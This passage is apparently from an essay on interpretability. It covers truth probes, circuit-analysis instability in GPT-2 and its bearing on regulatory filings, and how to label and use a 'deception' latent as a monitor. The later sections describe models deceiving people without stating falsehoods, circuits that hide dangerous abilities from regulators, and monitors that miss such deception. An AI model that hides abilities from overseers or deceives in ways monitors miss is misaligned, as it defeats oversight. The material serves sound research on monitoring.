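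Researchers could test these two readings with an invented town. Suppose 90 training documents written as gossip name one person as mayor, and 10 written as official records name another. In all other training examples, the official records are right and the gossip is wrong. If the model has learned which source is reliable and the direction represents truth, the probe should score the records' claim about the mayor higher. If the direction represents what most texts assert, the probe should score the gossip's claim higher.

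Another possible interpretation is "the answer I am going to give". *Not One Belief* (2026) describes a probe that researchers fitted after a model's first answer and then left unchanged as the conversation continued. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's reading moved with the answer the model kept. A change of belief would also produce this result, so the test should include cases where the model has a reason to give an answer it doesn't accept.

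In the middle layers of some models, one direction separates true from false statements about simple facts, including negated statements, but researchers can't yet say that this direction represents what the model believes.

### How analysts' choices change a circuit

Conflicts between interpretations matter more when a company has to submit one of them as evidence. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document a system's general logic, and gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to a meaningful explanation. Ajay Pravin Mahale's *Explanation Multiplicity* (August 2026) measures how much a statement based on a circuit depends on the analyst's choices.

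Mahale searched GPT-2 small for circuits that perform indirect object identification, and varied seven choices: the search objective, the ablation method, the prompt corruption method, the evaluation metric, the size threshold, the prompt wording and the random seed. Every option came from a published implementation. A fixed program turned each circuit into a statement about which layers dominate (early, middle or late) and how large the circuit is (sparse, moderate or distributed). Mahale settled the plan and the pass marks before the main run. One search objective crashed, which left 15,840 combinations. In 8,279 of these, no circuit passed the threshold. The other 7,561 produced a statement.

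The flip rate is the chance that two of these combinations produce different statements. With this many combinations, it is very nearly

F = 1 − Σ s²

where s is the share of combinations that produce a given statement, and the sum runs over all the statements. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", had a share of 41.1%, and "late layers, sparse" had 28.5%. Two analysts who chose combinations at random would both get the first 16.9% of the time and both get the second 8.1% of the time. The other seven statements add just under two percentage points, so the analysts would agree about 27% of the time and disagree 73.2% of the time. The two most common statements also contradict each other about where the model does the work.

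Half of all pairs of circuits shared 4% or less of their combined connections. The circuits mostly weren't interchangeable, although Makou and colleagues had found that different circuits can be. Two circuits gave the right answer on the same examples barely more often than expected by chance, with a kappa of 0.015. However, about a third of the circuits had only ten connections, and the smallest circuits were right only about half the time. Many analysts would probably reject such a circuit before filing anything.

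Some of these interpretations don't really conflict, because a circuit with 10 connections and one with 10,000 are different units. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and considered only which layers dominated, the flip rate fell to 27.1%. Fixing the evaluation metric, the most influential of the seven choices, still left the rate at 59.4%.

The figure of 27.1% looks reassuring partly because it includes circuits with 5,000 or more connections, which always gave the same statement. Random circuits of that size did too. Among the smaller sizes, the flip rate ranged from 34% to 58%. The real circuits did contain some information, since their overall flip rate was 27.5%, compared with 42.3% for random circuits matched for size.

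Mahale proposes that a statement is fit to file only if its share is at least 1 − α, where α is the tolerance for disagreement. Even a tolerance of 20% requires a share of at least 80%, but the most common statement had 41.1%. A much simpler statement for the person affected, which had only two possible versions, reached 72.9%, also below the threshold.

A provider who filed the most common statement would be filing one that 59% of the successful analyses didn't produce. A second analyst would probably reach a different conclusion, and a provider who tried several settings could file whichever result looked best. Under Mahale's protocol, providers would have to declare the range of defensible choices, publish the program that turns circuits into statements, and report how far the results agree across that range. Regulators wouldn't have to decide which choice was correct.

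The study covers one model and one task, and one of the four metrics accounts for 52% of the circuits that passed. Mahale's criterion also measures stability rather than correctness, so a wrong statement could pass if every published method made the same mistake. The statements concern only a circuit's location and size. A statement about what its units represent would depend on further choices.

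### What researchers can claim while a conflict lasts

Joshi and colleagues rank claims on a ladder that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed, and illustrate it with refusal:

| Level | Question | What a positive result supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do some activations predict refusal? | We can read refusal off this layer | This layer computes refusal |
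| Intervention | Does changing them change refusal? | We can control refusal here on the prompts we tested | This is the mechanism, or it will work on new attacks |
| Counterfactual | Would a certain change have made the model refuse this harmful request? | The change would have worked in this run | It would work for other requests |

Evidence at one level doesn't establish a claim at the next. To test a counterfactual claim about a network, researchers can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed, but they still have to specify what stays fixed when that activation changes. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that readers could interpret roughly half as stronger than the evidence supported. They judged the strength of each claim by verbs such as "encodes", so the figure doesn't mean that half the claims are false.

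Claims about prediction and control can hold even when researchers disagree about what a feature means. Marks and Tegmark can report that a direction classifies statements about cities, and that shifting activations along it changes the model's labels, whether the direction represents "true" or "commonly believed".

Different tasks require different amounts of certainty about the units. Sorting texts into two groups requires only a set of activations that separates them. Steering requires knowing which group of directions carries the concept, and editing one piece of knowledge requires isolating its own direction.

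Neel Nanda and others have argued that interpretability researchers should judge methods by whether they work on well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that we can learn little about new situations from success on such a task unless it rules out other internal explanations that would fit the task but fail elsewhere. For example, a monitor that detects truth and one that detects common belief would perform equally well until someone asked about a misconception.

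### Monitoring a "deception" feature

Suppose a latent is labeled "deception", and the tests so far fit three readings: the model is deceiving someone, the text is about deception, or the model is withholding information. The people monitoring the latent could report all three readings, choose one for their purpose, or withhold the label.

Reporting every reading is most useful when the readings require different responses. Williams and colleagues imagine three circuits that a researcher might call deceptive. One hides dangerous abilities from regulators, another keeps the home addresses of public figures private, and the third withholds a diagnosis from someone with chest pain and sends them to emergency care. All three conceal information, but developers should remove the first and keep the other two. If an alert lists the possible readings, the reviewer knows to check who is withholding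 what, and why. The list can become very long, since even tiny networks can have thousands of readings that haven't been ruled out, but grouping them by the response they require would keep it manageable.

Choosing an interpretation by purpose suits a first screening. Suppose the latent fires in 80% of deceptive transcripts and 5% of honest ones, and one transcript in 1,000 is deceptive. Out of 100,000 transcripts, it would flag 80 of the 100 deceptive ones and 4,995 honest ones. Only about 1.6% of the flags would be correct, but reviewers would have 5,075 transcripts to read instead of 100,000. They could use the latent this way without knowing what it represents, though they would need to measure these rates again whenever the model or the type of conversation changed.

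A probe for false statements would suit a narrower purpose. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) found that some models reliably deceive people without stating anything false. Anthropic similarly notes that the lie detectors in its own tests score only what a model asserts, and that a model can conceal a great deal without asserting a falsehood. Someone who chose "false statement" as the working label would have to tell reviewers that the monitor doesn't cover statements that are true but misleading.

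Withholding the label means listing the latent by number, with the texts that activate it and the effects of changing it. This makes people less likely to treat the latent's inactivity as a sign of honesty, as they might have done with the "deception" latents that stayed inactive during most of the lies in the secret-faction game. But researchers searching a catalogue for "deception" wouldn't find the latent, and those who use it often would probably give it an informal name anyway.

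The choice should depend on who will rely on the description. Screening staff can use a working label with known error rates, and investigators should see every interpretation that would change their response. In a safety case or a regulatory filing, withholding the label seems the best default until it has outperformed the alternatives on a test where their predictions differ. These readers usually can't rerun the experiments, and they may reasonably take "the deception feature did not fire" to mean that the model did not deceive anyone.
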